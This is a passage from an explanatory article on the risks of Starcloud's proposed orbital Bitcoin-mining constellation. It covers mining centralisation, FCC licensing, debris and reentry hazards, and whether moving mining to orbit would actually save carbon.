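But miners on the ground can respond. When a pool called GHash.io briefly reached about half of the hash rate in 2014, some of its members switched their machines to other pools. An owner can also unplug a suspicious machine or install different software. If Starcloud rented out space on its satellites, customers could choose their own pools, but Starcloud would still control their power and data link. An orbital industry with two or three operators would therefore pose a greater risk than today's pools.

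A mining company also has a reason not to attack Bitcoin, because an attack would lower the price of the coins it earns. That reason is weaker if the company could switch its satellites to AI.

Satellites could also fail together. If 90 percent of the hash rate were in orbit and a solar storm knocked it all out, blocks would arrive every 100 minutes. The next difficulty reset could be as much as 20 weeks away.

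### Permission to launch

Starcloud needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its constellation. The FCC accepted the application for review on March 13, 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). The FCC had not granted the license by November 25, when it approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the FCC called SpaceX's approval the first US authorization for a constellation of orbital data centers.

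SpaceX must have its first satellite in service by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers. Starcloud wants to fly at 600 to 850 kilometers, so it can infer little from that approval about how the FCC will judge its own plan.

Starcloud also asked the FCC to waive deployment deadlines and a financial bond. The Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, urged the FCC to refuse or postpone such waivers until Starcloud supplies more technical detail. The American Astronomical Society (2026) also filed comments. The dispute need not delay Starcloud-2, because a single satellite can fly under a separate license, as Starcloud-1 did.

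### Dead satellites

The FCC requires operators to remove a satellite from low orbit within five years of the end of its mission. Starcloud plans to do this with thrusters. If the thrusters fail at 850 kilometers, the satellite will take 16.2 years to fall, according to Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report*. It would fall sooner from a lower orbit, because the air is thicker there.

Starcloud promises that at least 99 percent of its satellites will leave orbit as planned and aims for more than 99.9 percent. In a fleet of 100,000 with five-year lives, a 1 percent failure rate would strand 200 satellites a year. If all of them failed at 850 kilometers, the number of dead satellites in orbit would eventually level off at about 3,200. At Starcloud's target rate, it would level off at about 320.

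The Secure World Foundation warns that small risks per satellite add up. US rules allow each satellite a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone when it falls. With 20,000 satellites coming down each year, that limit would permit an average of two casualties a year. Starcloud says it will design its satellites so that no piece hits the ground hard enough to hurt anyone, but it doesn't plan to rely on steering the satellites to a safe place.

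### Carbon savings

Johnston has claimed that a data center in orbit would cut carbon emissions tenfold over its life. Moving mining to orbit could save at most what miners emit now, which is 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year according to preliminary Cambridge figures. Low-carbon sources already supply 59.4 percent of miners' electricity.

Carbon dioxide from the launches would offset little of that. If each Starship burns about 1,200 tonnes of methane, it emits 3,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Four hundred flights a year would emit 1.3 million tonnes, about 3 percent of mining's current emissions.

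Building the satellites would also emit carbon dioxide. Over five years, moving mining to space could save 240 million tonnes, or about 233 million after subtracting launch emissions. With 300,000 tonnes of satellites, that is roughly 780 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of satellite. Manufacturing would have to emit more than that to cancel the saving, and even aluminum made with coal power emits only about 20 kilograms per kilogram. A large saving is therefore plausible if mining in space actually replaces mining on the ground.

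Besides carbon dioxide, rockets release soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere, where they can linger. Old satellites would bring back 60,000 tonnes of material a year, much of which would burn up into fine metal particles. The Secure World Foundation says scientists don't yet fully understand the effects of reentry on that scale.

The saving also depends on what happens to the power that miners give up. About 10 percent of the miners in Cambridge's survey had already assigned some power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40 percent of the rest were definitely exploring it. If AI data centers took over the mines' gas and coal power, the emissions would continue.
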